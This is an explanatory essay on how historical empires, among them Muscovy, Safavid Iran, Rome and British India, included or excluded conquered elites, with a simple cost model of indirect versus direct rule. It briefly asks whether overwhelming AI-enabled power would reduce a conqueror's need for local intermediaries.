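# How dominant empires treated conquered elites, and whether overwhelming AI power would change the calculation

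## What it means to include or exclude a conquered elite

An empire that takes over another society has to decide what to do with the princes, landlords, commanders, judges and clergy who used to run it. Some conquerors killed them or drove them out. Many others kept them in office, hired them or married into their families, often when nobody could have forced them to, because even a conqueror who can win every battle needs people to collect taxes. Rome, the Mongols, the Ottomans and the British in India made this choice differently. Anyone who held overwhelming power through artificial intelligence would face it too, but machines might then do the assessing, judging and policing that earlier conquerors needed local people to do.

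### Winning a war and running a province

A state can have great military superiority in a region but very little administrative capacity there, or the reverse. Military superiority is the ability to defeat any armed opponent in the region. Administrative capacity is having enough people who know the place, can assess a harvest or settle a boundary dispute, and will keep doing so year after year.

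Muscovy, the Russian state centred on Moscow, was in that position under Ivan IV ("the Terrible", reigned 1533–1584). To its east and south lay several Tatar states, including the khanate of Kazan on the Volga, that had grown out of the Golden Horde, the western part of the Mongol Empire. Moscow first tried to control Kazan by putting friendly khans on its throne. It turned to outright conquest in 1552 as a last resort because, according to Halperin's *Ivan IV and the Tatars* (2021), the Muscovites knew that conquest would cost them more than less direct control.

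They were right that taking and holding Kazan would be hard. Ivan needed three major campaigns to capture the city. His troops slaughtered most of its men, and a Muscovite governor moved in with a garrison. Revolts continued for most of the rest of the 1550s and broke out again as late as the early 1580s. Between punitive expeditions, Moscow had to work out how to administer a large population that was neither Russian nor Orthodox Christian.

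Moscow never annexed the Nogai Tatars, nomads of the steppe further south. Halperin writes that it lacked the administrative resources to govern their scattered camps, and he is unsure whether it could have kept up military pressure there either. Instead, Moscow used its control of pastures and trade to keep them as vassals.

The British also stopped short in southern India. They fought four wars against the kingdom of Mysore and took much of its territory, but left a smaller princely state standing. Naseemullah and Staniland (2016), in *Indirect Rule and Varieties of Governance*, attribute this to the prospect of further costly fighting. Mysore is therefore a less clear example than the Nogai steppe, because the work that would follow another war was only part of the reason the British held back.

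### The basic terms

A *conquered elite* is the people who held office, land, armed followers or religious authority in a society before an empire took it over. *Co-optation* means giving members of that elite office, income, status or security in return for serving the conqueror. *Exclusion* means denying them any share in rule.

An *intermediary* is a local power-holder who taxes, judges or polices a population on the conqueror's behalf. Under *indirect rule*, the conqueror leaves day-to-day government to intermediaries who have their own local authority. Under *direct rule*, the conqueror governs through officials it appoints, pays and can dismiss.

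Co-optation and indirect rule often go together, but they don't have to. After the fall of Kazan, many Tatars moved to Muscovy and received land in exchange for military service. They had income and status but did not govern anyone. Moscow settled the converts among them around Novgorod in the northwest, as far as possible from the steppe.

"Inclusion" also tends to cover several policies that an empire can pursue separately. It can recruit individuals, leave existing institutions in place, or extend legal status to a whole population. Muscovy abolished the khanate of Kazan but still took Kazan Tatars into its armies. At Kasimov, a town southeast of Moscow, it kept a Tatar khanate as an institution but chose who headed it. Sokolovsky and Saprynskaya (2019) point out in *Касимовское ханство и фигура Ураз-Мухаммеда* that Kasimov had no single ruling dynasty, and that its khans were in effect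 appointees and subjects of the Muscovite ruler, who provided for their upkeep.

Safavid Iran recruited individuals on a very large scale. Its shahs brought back captives, mostly Georgians, from wars in the Caucasus, converted the young men to Islam and trained them as soldiers and officials. *Include and Rule* (Khodarkovsky and Uyama, 2025), a comparison of Eurasian empires, cites a count in which such men held 21 of the 92 most important offices when Shah Abbas I died in 1629, and at least 23 of the top 37 posts thirty years later. This kind of recruitment can bypass a conquered elite entirely. Most of the Christian boys whom the Ottomans levied for state service, for example, were peasants' sons.

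Legal status is a separate kind of inclusion. Rome eventually gave citizenship to most of the free people it ruled. The British left hundreds of Indian princes on their thrones, and the princes' subjects had no recourse to British law.

We can't infer how ordinary people fared from how a conqueror treated their elite. A conqueror can share power with an elite that exploits everyone below it, or destroy an elite and then largely leave the rest of the population free to practice its religion. Moscow rewarded Nogai fighters by letting them buy prisoners of war as slaves, so including one group harmed another. In Kazan, Moscow ended the khanate and destroyed its mosques, but soon tolerated Islam because repeated rebellions had made forced conversion too dangerous.

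### Degrees of indirect rule

Scholars often sort colonies into directly and indirectly ruled ones and stop there. Naseemullah and Staniland argue that this hides too much, and they propose a scale based on the legal framework in force and on who actually uses force on the ground. Their examples come from British India and the states that followed it. Running from the least central control to the most, the scale has four types:

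- Suzerain rule: a prince or tribe runs its own internal affairs under its own laws and owes allegiance to the empire, as the Indian princely states did.
- Hybrid rule: the state and local leaders openly share authority and armed force under special laws, as in the tribal belt along the Afghan frontier.
- De jure rule: the ordinary law of the state applies on paper, but local strongmen or landlords do the enforcing, as in much of rural north India.
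- Direct rule: the state's own officials apply its law without intermediaries, as in Calcutta, Bombay and Madras.

Suzerain, hybrid and de jure rule are all forms of indirect rule. De jure rule is the hardest to spot because its written laws are the same as under direct rule. Its signs are private armies, private jails and landlords who control tax collection in practice.

One government could use several types of rule at once. After the British annexed Punjab in 1849, a single chief commissioner oversaw direct and de jure rule in the farming districts and hybrid rule in the tribal areas. Naseemullah and Staniland don't claim that the motives they find in South Asia carry over to other empires, and some cases elsewhere fit the scale awkwardly. The Kasimov Tatars ran their own domestic affairs, which looks like suzerain rule, but Moscow picked their khan, and a Muscovite governor probably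 administered the Russians who lived in the khanate. The scale also measures only who governs, so it leaves out how secure a particular prince's position is, which matters a good deal.

### Forms of exclusion

Exclusion comes in degrees too. A bar on high office is a mild form. Khodarkovsky and Uyama note that European empires rarely let people from conquered lands outside Christian Europe into the upper ranks of power, however many they employed in lower posts. A religious test is a similar bar, but one that conversion removes. For a long time, entry into the Russian nobility required conversion to Orthodox Christianity, and most of the families who converted had assimilated completely within three generations.

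Harsher forms of exclusion take away what the elite already has. A conqueror can confiscate the elite's land or revenue, or move its members away from their followers. In 1487 Moscow deposed Ali, the khan of Kazan, and sent him with his wives to the northern town of Vologda, where he died. The most extreme form is killing, as in Kazan in 1552.

A conqueror can apply these measures to different members of one family. Moscow converted Utiamysh, the boy heir to Kazan, to Christianity and, when he died young, buried him among its own rulers in the Archangel Cathedral. Suyun Bike, a khan's widow, had to marry Shah Ali, the Tatar prince whom Moscow had backed for the Kazan throne. Her marriage is hard to classify, but it was probably both an honour and a form of captivity.

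### The case of Semeon Bekbulatovich

Semeon Bekbulatovich is a good test of these definitions because he rose about as high as a conquered noble could. He was born a Muslim named Sain-Bulat and was a Chinggisid, a male-line descendant of Genghis Khan. On the steppe, only a Chinggisid could be khan. Khodarkovsky and Uyama write that he was taken prisoner during the conquest of Kazan in 1552. This is somewhat doubtful, because the chronicles first mention him in 1561, when he came to Moscow in the retinue of his aunt, Ivan's second bride. He may have been more of a guest than a captive. Either way, he belonged to the lineage that had ruled the states Muscovy was absorbing.

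Ivan made Semeon khan of Kasimov. In 1573 Semeon converted to Christianity, which allowed him to marry Anastasia Mstislavskaia, a descendant of Ivan's grandfather. In 1575 Ivan gave up the throne and named Semeon grand prince of all Rus. Semeon reigned for about a year, but Ivan kept the real power. Halperin points out that Semeon was never crowned and never held the title of tsar of all Rus.

Historians still disagree about why Ivan did it. Khodarkovsky and Uyama think he probably wanted to frighten the boyars (high nobles) into submission. Most scholars read the petition Ivan addressed to his stand-in as buffoonery, but *Simeon Bekbulatovich and the question of the «literary game»* traces his behaviour to his religious experience.

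When Ivan took the throne back in 1576, he gave Semeon the principality of Tver. Ivan's son Fedor took it away in 1585. Semeon later went blind, which Khodarkovsky and Uyama attribute to poison. In 1606 a new ruler forced him to become a monk, and he died in a Moscow monastery in 1616. Halperin (2021) observes in *Seeing the Future in Muscovy in 1584* that no seventeenth-century tsar repeated the experiment.

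He was included by the definition of co-optation. He had office, income and rank, he married into the ruling family, and he served in return, including as a commander in Ivan's war in Livonia on the Baltic. But his grandest title carried no power, and the ruler had given him everything he held and could take it back. He had no army or territory of his own to fall back on, and the khanate of Kasimov went on under another khan.

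His ancestry made him useful to Ivan, who wanted a figurehead with a plausible claim to rule. After Ivan's death, contenders for the throne feared him as a rival because of that same claim.

Ivan's eccentricity doesn't explain Semeon's fate, since later rulers did most of the damage. The same thing happened in Safavid Iran. Allahverdi Khan, from a noble Georgian family, rose to command the whole army under Abbas I, and his son Imam Quli Khan became a general and governor. The next shah, Safi, distrusted his predecessor's appointees and had Imam Quli Khan and his sons killed.

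Revocable inclusion, then, brings real benefits, but it is worth much less than its titles suggest. The holder keeps the benefits only while the present ruler finds him useful, and the next ruler may take them away. A favourite without followers is easy for the conqueror to remove, but he also has less to offer. A prince who still has his own soldiers and tax collectors can use them to govern a province, and they also make him harder to discard.

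### What "cheaper" and "more durable" mean

The usual case for including conquered elites is that it costs less than replacing them and lasts longer. Both claims need a yardstick.

"Cheaper" means higher net revenue, which is what the conqueror collects minus the costs of rule. Those costs include garrisons, officials, suppressing revolts and whatever the intermediaries receive or keep. Administrators watched these sums. In 1920 the British governor of the North West Frontier Province, discussing higher payments to a tribal militia, said he was "averse to giving a penny more than is absolutely necessary".

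Gross revenue alone can mislead. In 1910–11, two large provinces of British India, Madras and the United Provinces, raised 64.9 million and 67 million rupees in tax from roughly equal areas of farmland. In Madras, where the state mostly taxed cultivators directly, officials took 1.8 million coercive actions to recover what people owed. In the United Provinces, where landlords stood between the state and cultivators, they took 216,000. Naseemullah and Staniland use these figures to show that the state was much more deeply involved in Madras. The figures are weaker evidence on cost, because they count legal actions rather than rupees and leave out the landlords' share and the pressure landlords put on their tenants.

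"More durable" covers three measures: how many years the conqueror held the territory, how often it revolted, and whether the elite stayed loyal in a crisis. The same case can rate well on one measure and badly on another. Moscow conquered Kazan in 1552, ruled it by garrison, and has held it ever since, but it spent decades putting down revolts there.

Loyalty in a crisis is the hardest of the three to judge beforehand. Giorgi Saakadze, a Georgian noble, fled to the Safavids in 1612, served them with distinction and became governor of Tbilisi. In 1624 the shah sent him with an army to crush a Georgian uprising, but he changed sides and helped the rebels destroy the army.

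Even with good measures, comparing included elites with excluded ones can mislead because of *selection effects*. A selection effect is a misleading pattern that arises when the cases we see are not a fair sample, or when rulers chose where to use a policy. Orissa in eastern India is an example. The British took the region in the early 1800s, absorbed roughly half of it, and left the rest to local chieftains. By 1935 the absorbed districts owed 389 rupees of land revenue per square mile, compared with 157 in the chieftains' states.

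In Naseemullah and Staniland's reading, the British left the poorer land to the chieftains because the extra tax was unlikely to cover the cost of running it, so the gap in revenue doesn't mean that British officials were two and a half times better at raising it. More than a century of different government may also have widened the gap, but the two figures aren't enough to tell by how much.

The same problem affects comparisons of loyalty. If conquerors co-opted only the elites who already seemed friendly, those elites would revolt less often even if co-optation had no effect on their loyalty.

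One way around this is a *natural experiment*, in which some places came under a policy and others did not, almost by accident, so that their later outcomes can be compared. Suppose a mapmaker's error had put one Orissa village under a chieftain and its neighbour, with the same soil and crops, under a British collector. A lasting difference between the two would be evidence that the form of rule mattered. Conquerors seldom left such decisions to chance, so these comparisons are scarce.

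## Why ruling through local elites can be cheaper than replacing them

European empires governed much of Africa and Asia with very few officials and soldiers of their own. The historian Ronald Robinson attributed this to collaboration. In *Non-European foundations of European imperialism* (1972), he argued that local elites helped create the colonial empires, keep them running and eventually end them.

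Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, in *Cooperation and Empire*, concede that this may have been a truism, though most earlier historians had overlooked it. They are wary of the word "collaboration", which reminds French and German readers of service to the Nazis and implies treason to nations that did not exist yet. They mostly prefer "cooperation", but warn that people often cooperated under threat. When they stopped cooperating, the colonial state usually tried to force them with violence.

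Even if an empire depended on local elites, they may have been poor value. The claim that they cost less than the alternative has five premises:

- Local elites know who can pay.
- People obey them without a garrison.
- Replacing them disrupts revenue.
- Excluded elites lead revolts.
- Included elites have something to lose.

All five are plausible, and all five have exceptions that matter.

### Local elites know who can pay

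A tax collector needs to know who farms which field and how good the harvest was. Myerson (2024), in *Local Politics in Nations and Empires*, points out that only people who live nearby and know both the person and the property can answer such questions. Villagers were doing so long before there were states, since farming began about 10,000 years ago and the first national state appeared about 5,000 years later. A conqueror who leaves the village headman in place retains access to this local knowledge.

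The British relied on local elites to govern in Africa. According to Myerson's *Stabilization Lessons from the British Empire* (2022), one district officer might be responsible for 50,000 people and would tour his district on foot for a couple of months a year. Frederick Lugard, one of the founders of British rule in Nigeria, Uganda and Malawi, described how taxation was supposed to work. A headman, directed by a chief, assessed what each resident owed, and the district officer heard complaints and backed up the collection.

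But a headman who knows more than the district officer can also cheat him. If the headman reports a bad harvest, an officer who hasn't seen the fields can't tell whether it's true. This is a *principal-agent problem*, the difficulty of getting someone to act for you when their interests differ from yours and you can't fully see what they do. Lugard's system gave the headman and the chief fixed shares of the tax, so they earned more when more came in. That helps, but it wouldn't stop a headman from taking a bribe to under-assess his neighbour.

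Rulers can also acquire local knowledge themselves. District officers kept notebooks listing villages, tax data and how each chief was chosen, and left notes for their successors. *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, a study of armed groups in eastern Congo, concludes that indirect rule is temporary, and that rulers drop it once they have enough skill to replace the local elite.

### People obey them without a garrison

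Early imperial Rome had enormous land borders but usually fewer than 30 legions, or no more than about 350,000 men including auxiliaries. Padró i Miquel and Yared (2012) explain in *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* that Rome could manage with so few because client kings and tribes did much of the security work. Their best example is Herod, king of Judea. Rome stationed no troops there during his reign but later needed up to three legions.

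Herod's subjects knew that Rome backed him, however, so fear of Rome, rather than his own authority, may have kept them quiet. A single legion could threaten several client rulers and their peoples at once. Sharing a garrison among many provinces was cheaper than giving each its own, but Rome still had to pay for the legion. Herod's authority also didn't pass smoothly to his sons, and Rome had to intervene when they fought over the succession.

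Imperial backing can even weaken the authority that made an elite useful. British officials in Africa often gave a chief more power than custom allowed and made him accountable only to the district officer. *Stabilization Lessons from the British Empire* discusses the work of Mahmood Mamdani, a critic of colonial rule who calls the result despotism. In eastern Nigeria, where people had no tradition of submitting to a hereditary monarch, Lugard still looked for individuals who could serve as chiefs. Chiefs who owe their position to the empire need its police to keep it. The case for ruling through local elites is much stronger when they had a following before the conquest and kept it afterwards.

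### Replacing them disrupts revenue

New officials take time to learn a province. Until they do, farmers who don't know whether the new government will respect their claims have less reason to plant or to dig a well. Myerson argues that this difficulty never entirely goes away under direct rule. Rulers move governors from province to province so that people remember they owe obedience to the ruler, not the governor, but a governor who expects to leave has little reason to care about the province's long-term prosperity. Successful autocracies have therefore relied on two kinds of people: travelling administrators, whom Myerson calls mandarins, and a rooted local gentry with enough power to protect investments.

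However, the disruption from replacing an elite is mostly a one-off cost, while an elite left in place takes its share every year. Leaving tax collection to powerful landlords may also make a province poorer. The economists Abhijit Banerjee and Lakshmi Iyer compared parts of India where the British had governed through *zamindars*, landlords with a hereditary right to collect revenue, with parts where they had not. Decades after independence, the zamindar areas had lower agricultural productivity and higher infant mortality. But the British had granted the zamindars their powers, so this is better evidence about landlord rule than about keeping an old elite in place.

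### Excluded elites lead revolts, and included elites have something to lose

A dispossessed noble has a grievance, and often followers who will act on it. Machiavelli observed that some kingdoms are easy to invade but hard to conquer. Myerson attributes this to strong local gentry, who keep much of the revenue. The king therefore has less to spend on defending his frontier, but an invader who gets past him still has to deal with each of the gentry.

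Inclusion gives these people a reason to stay quiet. Myerson uses the term *moral-hazard rent* for the expected reward that makes good service worth more to an official than abusing his office. Rulers can make each payment go further by delaying it until the end of the official's career or by promising positions to his children. They can also offer rewards other than money. The Nizam of Hyderabad, who ruled a large state in southern India, cooperated with the British on the condition that they gave him troops he could use against his Indian rivals.

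Included elites revolt too, and they are sometimes better placed to do so. Arminius, a noble of the Germanic Cherusci, held Roman citizenship. In AD 9 he led the uprising that ambushed and destroyed three Roman legions. Giorgi Saakadze led a similar attack on the Safavid army he was helping to lead against Georgian rebels. Killing or deporting an elite is brutal, but it removes a source of leaders for a revolt. The case for inclusion therefore needs evidence that included elites revolt less often than excluded ones, which individual examples can't provide.

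### When there is an elite worth keeping

These premises hold much better in some conquered societies than in others. *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (Gerring, Ziblatt and colleagues, 2011) predicts that, other things being equal, a conqueror will rule more indirectly where the conquered society was already more centralised. One plausible reason is that a working state has leaders who can strike a bargain with the conqueror and make everyone else keep it. No single chief can do that where authority is scattered among hundreds of villages.

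Rome's frontiers fit this fairly well. Padró i Miquel and Yared write that client kingdoms in the east were well organised, and Rome mainly had to step in when heirs quarrelled. In the west, tribal leaders had looser control, so Rome used force more often and against whole populations. The Nogai Tatars fit less well, because Moscow ruled them indirectly more because it was short of administrators than because they were well organised.

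The best evidence comes from colonial Africa. *Continuity or Change?* (Müller-Crepon, 2020) used local administrative data from eight British colonies and found that the British put in less administrative effort, and devolved more power, where centralised institutions already existed. French colonies did not show this pattern. French rule ended the line of succession in seven out of ten precolonial polities, twice the share under British rule.

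Müller-Crepon gives three reasons for the difference: the French followed a centralised blueprint, had a republican ideology that aimed to transform society, and had more administrative resources. Only the last is clearly about cost. A government that disapproves of kings may remove them even when keeping them would be cheaper, so the cost argument applies better to conquerors who cared mainly about revenue and order.

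### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the premises fit together. All its numbers are fictitious.

Suppose a province could yield revenue of R in a year. If the conqueror rules through the local elite, he receives:

(1 − s)R − m − pL

Here s is the share the elite keeps, m is the cost of supervising it, p is the yearly chance of a revolt and L is what a revolt costs. If he replaces the elite with his own officials, he receives:

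kR − g − qL

Here k is the fraction of the revenue his officials collect, g is the cost of officials and garrisons, and q is the chance of revolt under direct rule.

Suppose a conquered province can produce 100 in revenue. If the conqueror rules through the local elite, the elite keeps 40 and supervising it costs 5. There is also a 2% chance of a revolt that would cost 200, an expected loss of 4, so the conqueror nets 51. If the conqueror replaces the elite, it collects only 70 and pays 25 to administer the province itself. The chance of revolt rises to 8%, an expected loss of 16, so it nets 29. The conqueror is therefore better off keeping the elite, even though the elite takes 40% of the revenue.

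He would in fact concede more than that if he had to. Setting the two yields equal gives the largest share he would accept:

s* = (1 − k) + (g − m)/R + (q − p)L/R

With these numbers, s* = 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.62. The terms are the values of three of the elite's advantages: its knowledge of who can pay (0.30), its ability to govern without expensive officials and garrisons (0.20), and the lower risk of revolt (0.12).

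Now let the conqueror get better at direct rule, while everything about indirect rule stays the same:

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction collected directly (k) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Officials and garrisons (g) | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Chance of revolt under direct rule (q) | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Yield of direct rule | 29 | 62 | 81 |
| Largest share the ruler would concede (s*) | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

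In the middle column, the conqueror no longer wants to pay 40%, but he would still rather keep the elite at 25% than replace it. In the late column, he would concede at most 10%. Anything that lets him assess and police a province without local help, such as a land survey, a railway or advanced AI, moves him toward the late column.

Whether a bargain is still possible depends on the smallest share the elite will accept. If it would flee or fight rather than accept less than 15%, the two sides can agree on a share in the early and middle columns but not in the late one. As direct rule gets cheaper, the elite's terms first get worse, and eventually the empire has no reason to include it.

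An elite can also become willing to accept less if its alternatives get worse. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served the Mughal and Bengal governments, offered his services to the British in the 1770s. He described how East India Company officials were draining Bengal's wealth at the expense of its nobility and people. But the Mughal centre was in decline, and the British were the patrons available.

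The calculation treats the chance of revolt as fixed, but an elite whose share has just fallen has less to lose by revolting. In the middle column, a conqueror who leaves the elite 25% gets 66, compared with 62 from direct rule. If the cut angers the elite enough to raise p, the chance of revolt, from 0.02 to 0.05, he gets only 60 and would do better to replace it. Cutting an elite's share can therefore make direct rule worthwhile sooner.

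The formula also leaves out the cost of the changeover. Suppose replacing the elite costs 80 in lost taxes and fighting. A conqueror who already pays the elite 40% gains 11 a year from replacing them in the middle column, so he needs more than seven years to recover the cost. In the late column he gains 30 a year and recovers it in under three years. A ruler who is unsure how long he will hold the province might reasonably leave a fairly expensive elite in place.

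### Controlling an intermediary the ruler cannot watch

The terms m and p hide most of the principal-agent problem, which Padró i Miquel and Yared study directly. In their mathematical model, a ruler relies on an intermediary to prevent "disturbances" such as riots, raids or tax evasion.

In each period, the ruler either leaves the intermediary to prevent disturbances or takes over the job by force. If left alone, the intermediary privately decides whether to make an effort. Effort makes large disturbances less likely but can't rule them out, so when one happens the ruler doesn't know whether negligence or bad luck caused it. Both sides are better off with a hard-working intermediary than with an intervention, but the ruler would rather intervene than tolerate an idle one. Neither side can commit to future behaviour.

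The best arrangement available to the ruler and the intermediary alternates between two phases. In the cooperative phase, the intermediary works to prevent disturbances and the ruler stays out. If a disturbance exceeds a certain size, the ruler intervenes with more force than he needs to restore order, and after a while he lets cooperation resume. The intermediary really does make an effort in the cooperative phase, so the ruler is punishing him for bad luck. But if the ruler always forgave him, the intermediary would have no reason to work.

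The punishment has to be temporary. A ruler who could bind himself would threaten to intervene permanently, and the threat would be so frightening that he would seldom need to carry it out. But harsh force is expensive, and a ruler with no prospect of renewed cooperation would rather run the province himself with as little force as possible. He will pay for extra harshness only if cooperation is coming back, so harsher punishments have to be shorter. The best level of force, i*, satisfies:

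A / g′(i*) = [(πp − πa)χ + A·i*] / [g(i*) − η]

In this equation, A is the cost to the ruler of one more unit of force, g(i) is the harm that force i does to the intermediary, and g′(i) is the extra harm from a little more force. (This g is separate from the cost of officials in the worked example.) The expected disturbances are πp when the ruler intervenes and πa when the intermediary works hard. Each unit of disturbance costs the ruler χ, and effort costs the intermediary η. The left side is the ruler's cost of hurting the intermediary a bit more by using more force, and the right side is the cost of doing so by intervening for longer. The two costs are equal at i*.

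Padró i Miquel and Yared see this cycle on Rome's German frontier. After Germanic tribes led by Arminius destroyed three Roman legions in AD 9, the Roman general Germanicus led an extremely brutal campaign across the Rhine in AD 14–16. The emperor Tiberius then recalled him, claiming he himself had achieved more in Germany by policy than by force. Rome went back to holding the tribes responsible for raids from their land, and it sent further punitive expeditions in 21, 42 and 50. It even made a nephew of Arminius king of the Cherusci, Arminius's own tribe.

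The sequence fits the model, but Padró i Miquel and Yared offer it as an illustration and don't claim to have tested the model. Arminius also organised the disturbance himself, which makes him an awkward example of an intermediary who failed to prevent one.

In the model, if force becomes cheaper for the ruler, punishments become harsher but rarer, and both the ruler and the intermediary do better in the cooperative phase. So a conqueror who gets better weapons doesn't necessarily have less use for intermediaries. Better administration is a greater threat to them, because the ruler has a reason to delegate only as long as a hard-working intermediary can control disturbances better than the ruler can.

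A ruler can also punish an intermediary by replacing him with another member of the elite. Padró i Miquel and Yared show that if a new intermediary is easy enough to find and install, the ruler punishes only by dismissal, and otherwise only by intervention. Rome tended to demote individual kings in the east and to punish whole tribes in the west. An elite as a group can therefore have a secure place in an empire while each member's own position is very insecure, especially if a cousin or rival is waiting to replace him.

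### Why a strong conqueror's promises are hard to believe

An elite that gives up its fortresses and soldiers for a share of the revenue has to trust the conqueror to keep paying. This is a *commitment problem*, the difficulty of making a promise believable when you could later gain by breaking it.

Myerson finds the same difficulty in all political leadership. A leader promises his supporters rewards because he needs them to win. Once he has beaten his rivals, he can enjoy power without many of them and is tempted to forget what he owes. Landes, in *The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion* (2010), goes further and argues that a disparity of power itself tempts the stronger side to exploit it. Landes was explaining why empires expand, but a conquered elite still faces the same disparity after the conquest, and a stronger conqueror is less bound by his promises.

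The most common safeguard is that both sides expect to keep dealing with each other. In the early column of the worked example, a conqueror could let the elite collect the year's taxes and then seize the elite's 40. But he would then have to rule directly, losing 22 a year, and within two years he would be worse off than if he had kept his word.

This protection weakens as direct rule improves. In the middle column, a conqueror who seizes the share of an elite on 25% gains 25 once and loses only 4 a year, so his losses take more than six years to exceed his gain. In the late column, a conqueror who had promised 40% makes an extra 30 a year by breaking the promise.

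Repeated dealings also protect an elite only as long as the ruler cares about the future and somebody remembers the bargain. New rulers can undo what old ones promised, as Semeon Bekbulatovich found after Ivan's death. Lugard worried about a smaller version of this problem, because district officers moved every few years. According to *Stabilization Lessons from the British Empire*, he required each officer to write down any conversation in which he made a promise to a local leader. The next officer could then see what his predecessor had promised, but the local leader still depended on other British officials to enforce the promise.

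A reputation for fair dealing can help a conqueror who still has other elites to win over. If he cheats the first prince to submit, the next will be harder to persuade. Myerson cites the Greek writer Xenophon, who wrote that captains flocked to Cyrus the Great, founder of the Persian Empire, because he reliably rewarded good service. Xenophon idealises Cyrus, but the logic is sound for a ruler who is still recruiting.

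A conqueror's concern for his reputation for keeping promises protects an elite much less after the conquests stop, because he may no longer need anyone else to trust him. Even during an expansion, people far away may not hear about a broken promise, or may believe the conqueror when he says that the victim was plotting against him. Elites are therefore best protected if they submit while the conqueror still has powerful enemies, which is also when they can get the best terms.

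Shared institutions can outlast a war of conquest. In Myerson's account, a leader's promises become credible when his main supporters meet regularly in a court or council, where they can see how he treats each of them, and when he would fall from power if he lost their confidence. Both conditions matter, because a council that can only watch the ruler break his promises gives its members little protection.

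Some empires gave local notables at least a right of appeal. City councils in the Roman Empire could complain to the emperor about a governor. In Spanish America, towns could appeal a governor's decisions to a regional court, the *audiencia*, and to the king's council in Spain.

The citizens of those Spanish towns, however, were mainly conquistadors and their descendants, and their militias were the first line of defence against indigenous revolt. The courts helped the crown keep its promises to these settlers, who together with the crown's officials could overwhelm the native communities and states. An institution that helps an empire keep its promises to its own elite can therefore leave a conquered elite that is excluded from it weaker than before.

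The courts also did not stop the crown from changing the terms for the settlers. Administrative reforms after 1782 increased the central government's share of revenue in Spanish America. Myerson, citing work by Chiovelli and colleagues, writes that the reforms also gave the local gentry less reason to preserve the empire's authority in their provinces after the French invaded Spain in 1807.

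## Extending citizenship: Rome

Roman citizenship was harder to take away than the favours Ivan IV gave Semeon Bekbulatovich. It was a legal status, the children of two citizens inherited it, and emperors seldom cancelled their predecessors' grants. A conquered noble who accepted it could be fairly confident that it would outlast the man who granted it.

Philip V of Macedon admired the policy even while he was at war with Rome. In 214 BC he urged the Greek city of Larissa to take in more citizens, noting that the Romans gave citizenship even to freed slaves. He also praised them for founding almost seventy colonies. Coşkun (2009), in *Roman Citizenship in the Context of Empire Building and Cultural Encounters*, points out that this colonisation meant dispossessing a great many defeated people.

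Rome could enslave some members of a conquered population and make others citizens. According to the Roman historian Livy, when Rome captured the Etruscan city of Veii in 396 BC, it sold the surviving inhabitants into slavery. A few years later it gave citizenship to people from Veii who had defected to Rome during the war.

### What each status gave and what Rome got for it

Rome had several grades of inclusion, and it expected something different in return for each.

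| Status | What it gave | What Rome got |
|---|---|---|
| Italian ally (until the 80s BC) | Self-government under a treaty | Soldiers every year |
| Latin right | Citizenship for a town's senior magistrates and their families | Landowners willing to run the town and collect its taxes |
| Auxiliary service | Citizenship after about 25 years in the army | Experienced soldiers |
| Equestrian rank | Army commands and administrative posts | Officers and administrators |
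| Senatorial rank | The highest commands and governorships | The support of the richest provincial families |

The Latin right takes its name from Rome's neighbours in Latium, but Rome later gave it to towns that had no connection with the region. Coşkun dates its most useful feature, a path to Roman citizenship for the leading men of Latin towns, to the 120s BC. Rome introduced it in response to the recent revolt of the Latin colony of Fregellae, and required military service and a year in local office. Under the emperors, holding office was enough.

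In *The Spread of Roman Citizenship, 14-212 CE*, Lavan (2016) estimates that the number of towns with the Latin right grew from 100–120 in AD 14 to between 600 and 1,000 by 212. Most had only four or six senior magistrates, so each town produced only a few new citizens a year. But these were the people Rome most needed, because former magistrates sat on the town councils, which divided up the tax bill and collected the money. Lavan puts this propertied class at 1–2% of the free population.

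Granting citizenship also cost Rome little revenue, because new citizens in the provinces generally went on paying tax on their land. Magistrates received citizenship for work they had already done, which fits Myerson's point that rulers get more from a reward by delaying it.

Citizenship was still worth having because, in Lavan's account, it protected people from summary violence by Roman officials and let them appeal against a death sentence. In the Acts of the Apostles, Paul of Tarsus escapes a flogging in Jerusalem by telling the officer in charge that he is a citizen.

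Auxiliary soldiers served in regiments separate from the legions, and most joined as non-citizens. By about AD 130 these regiments had places for some 218,000 men. Lavan assumes that between 35% and 55% of recruits survived the 25 years of service that earned citizenship, so many died before receiving it. Until 140, a veteran's existing children became citizens along with him.

Only the rich could hold equestrian or senatorial rank. By the end of the second century, men from the provinces formed a clear majority of the Senate, according to *The Imperial Senate* (2022). They came from thirty provinces but only a little over 200 cities.

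A seat in the Senate also took a man away from home. Every senator had his legal home in Rome, had to attend meetings there, and needed permission to visit most provinces, including his own. Emperors very rarely posted a senator to his native province. Some senators kept up their local ties anyway, and a few retired to their home towns. But most spent their careers away from the tenants and townspeople who might have followed them in a revolt.

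### The Social War

Rome's refusal to extend citizenship could lead to revolt, as it did among its Italian allies in the Social War (from *socii*, Latin for "allies"). When the war began in 91 BC, no more than a third of people in the Italian peninsula had Roman citizenship. The allies supplied a large share of the soldiers who had conquered the Mediterranean, but they had no vote on the wars they fought. They also had to pay for their own troops, while Roman citizens in Italy had paid no direct tax since 167 BC.

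Roman politicians had argued about extending citizenship since the 120s BC. Many citizens opposed it because they expected to lose influence or resources. In 91 BC the tribune Livius Drusus proposed a general grant of citizenship, but his proposal failed and he was murdered. A group of allies then sent the Senate an ultimatum and went to war when the Senate rejected it.

The rebels set up their own state, with a capital, a senate and coins showing an Italian bull trampling the Roman she-wolf. The traditional death toll is 200,000 soldiers, with no count of civilians.

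Rome lost a consul in battle in 90 BC. Late that year it offered citizenship to the allies who had stayed loyal. It then beat the rebels on most fronts but gave citizenship to them too, and by 87 BC all free Italians south of the river Po were citizens. Coşkun stresses that Rome conceded citizenship only once it had regained control. That is true of the grants to defeated rebels, but Rome was still far from certain of winning when it made the first offer.

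To make the new citizens' votes count for less, Rome kept them out of most of the 35 tribes, the groups in which Romans voted, until the census of 70/69 BC.

Historians disagree about what the allies wanted. Peter Brunt argued in an essay on Italian aims in the war that they wanted citizenship itself, above all for the political rights that came with it. Ancient writers support him, and the war began just after a proposal to give the allies citizenship had failed. Henrik Mouritsen, in *Italian Unification* (1998), replied that those writers lived long after the Italians had become Romans and inferred the allies' aims from the war's outcome. In his view, the allies wanted to end Roman domination. They founded a rival state, which gives his view some support.

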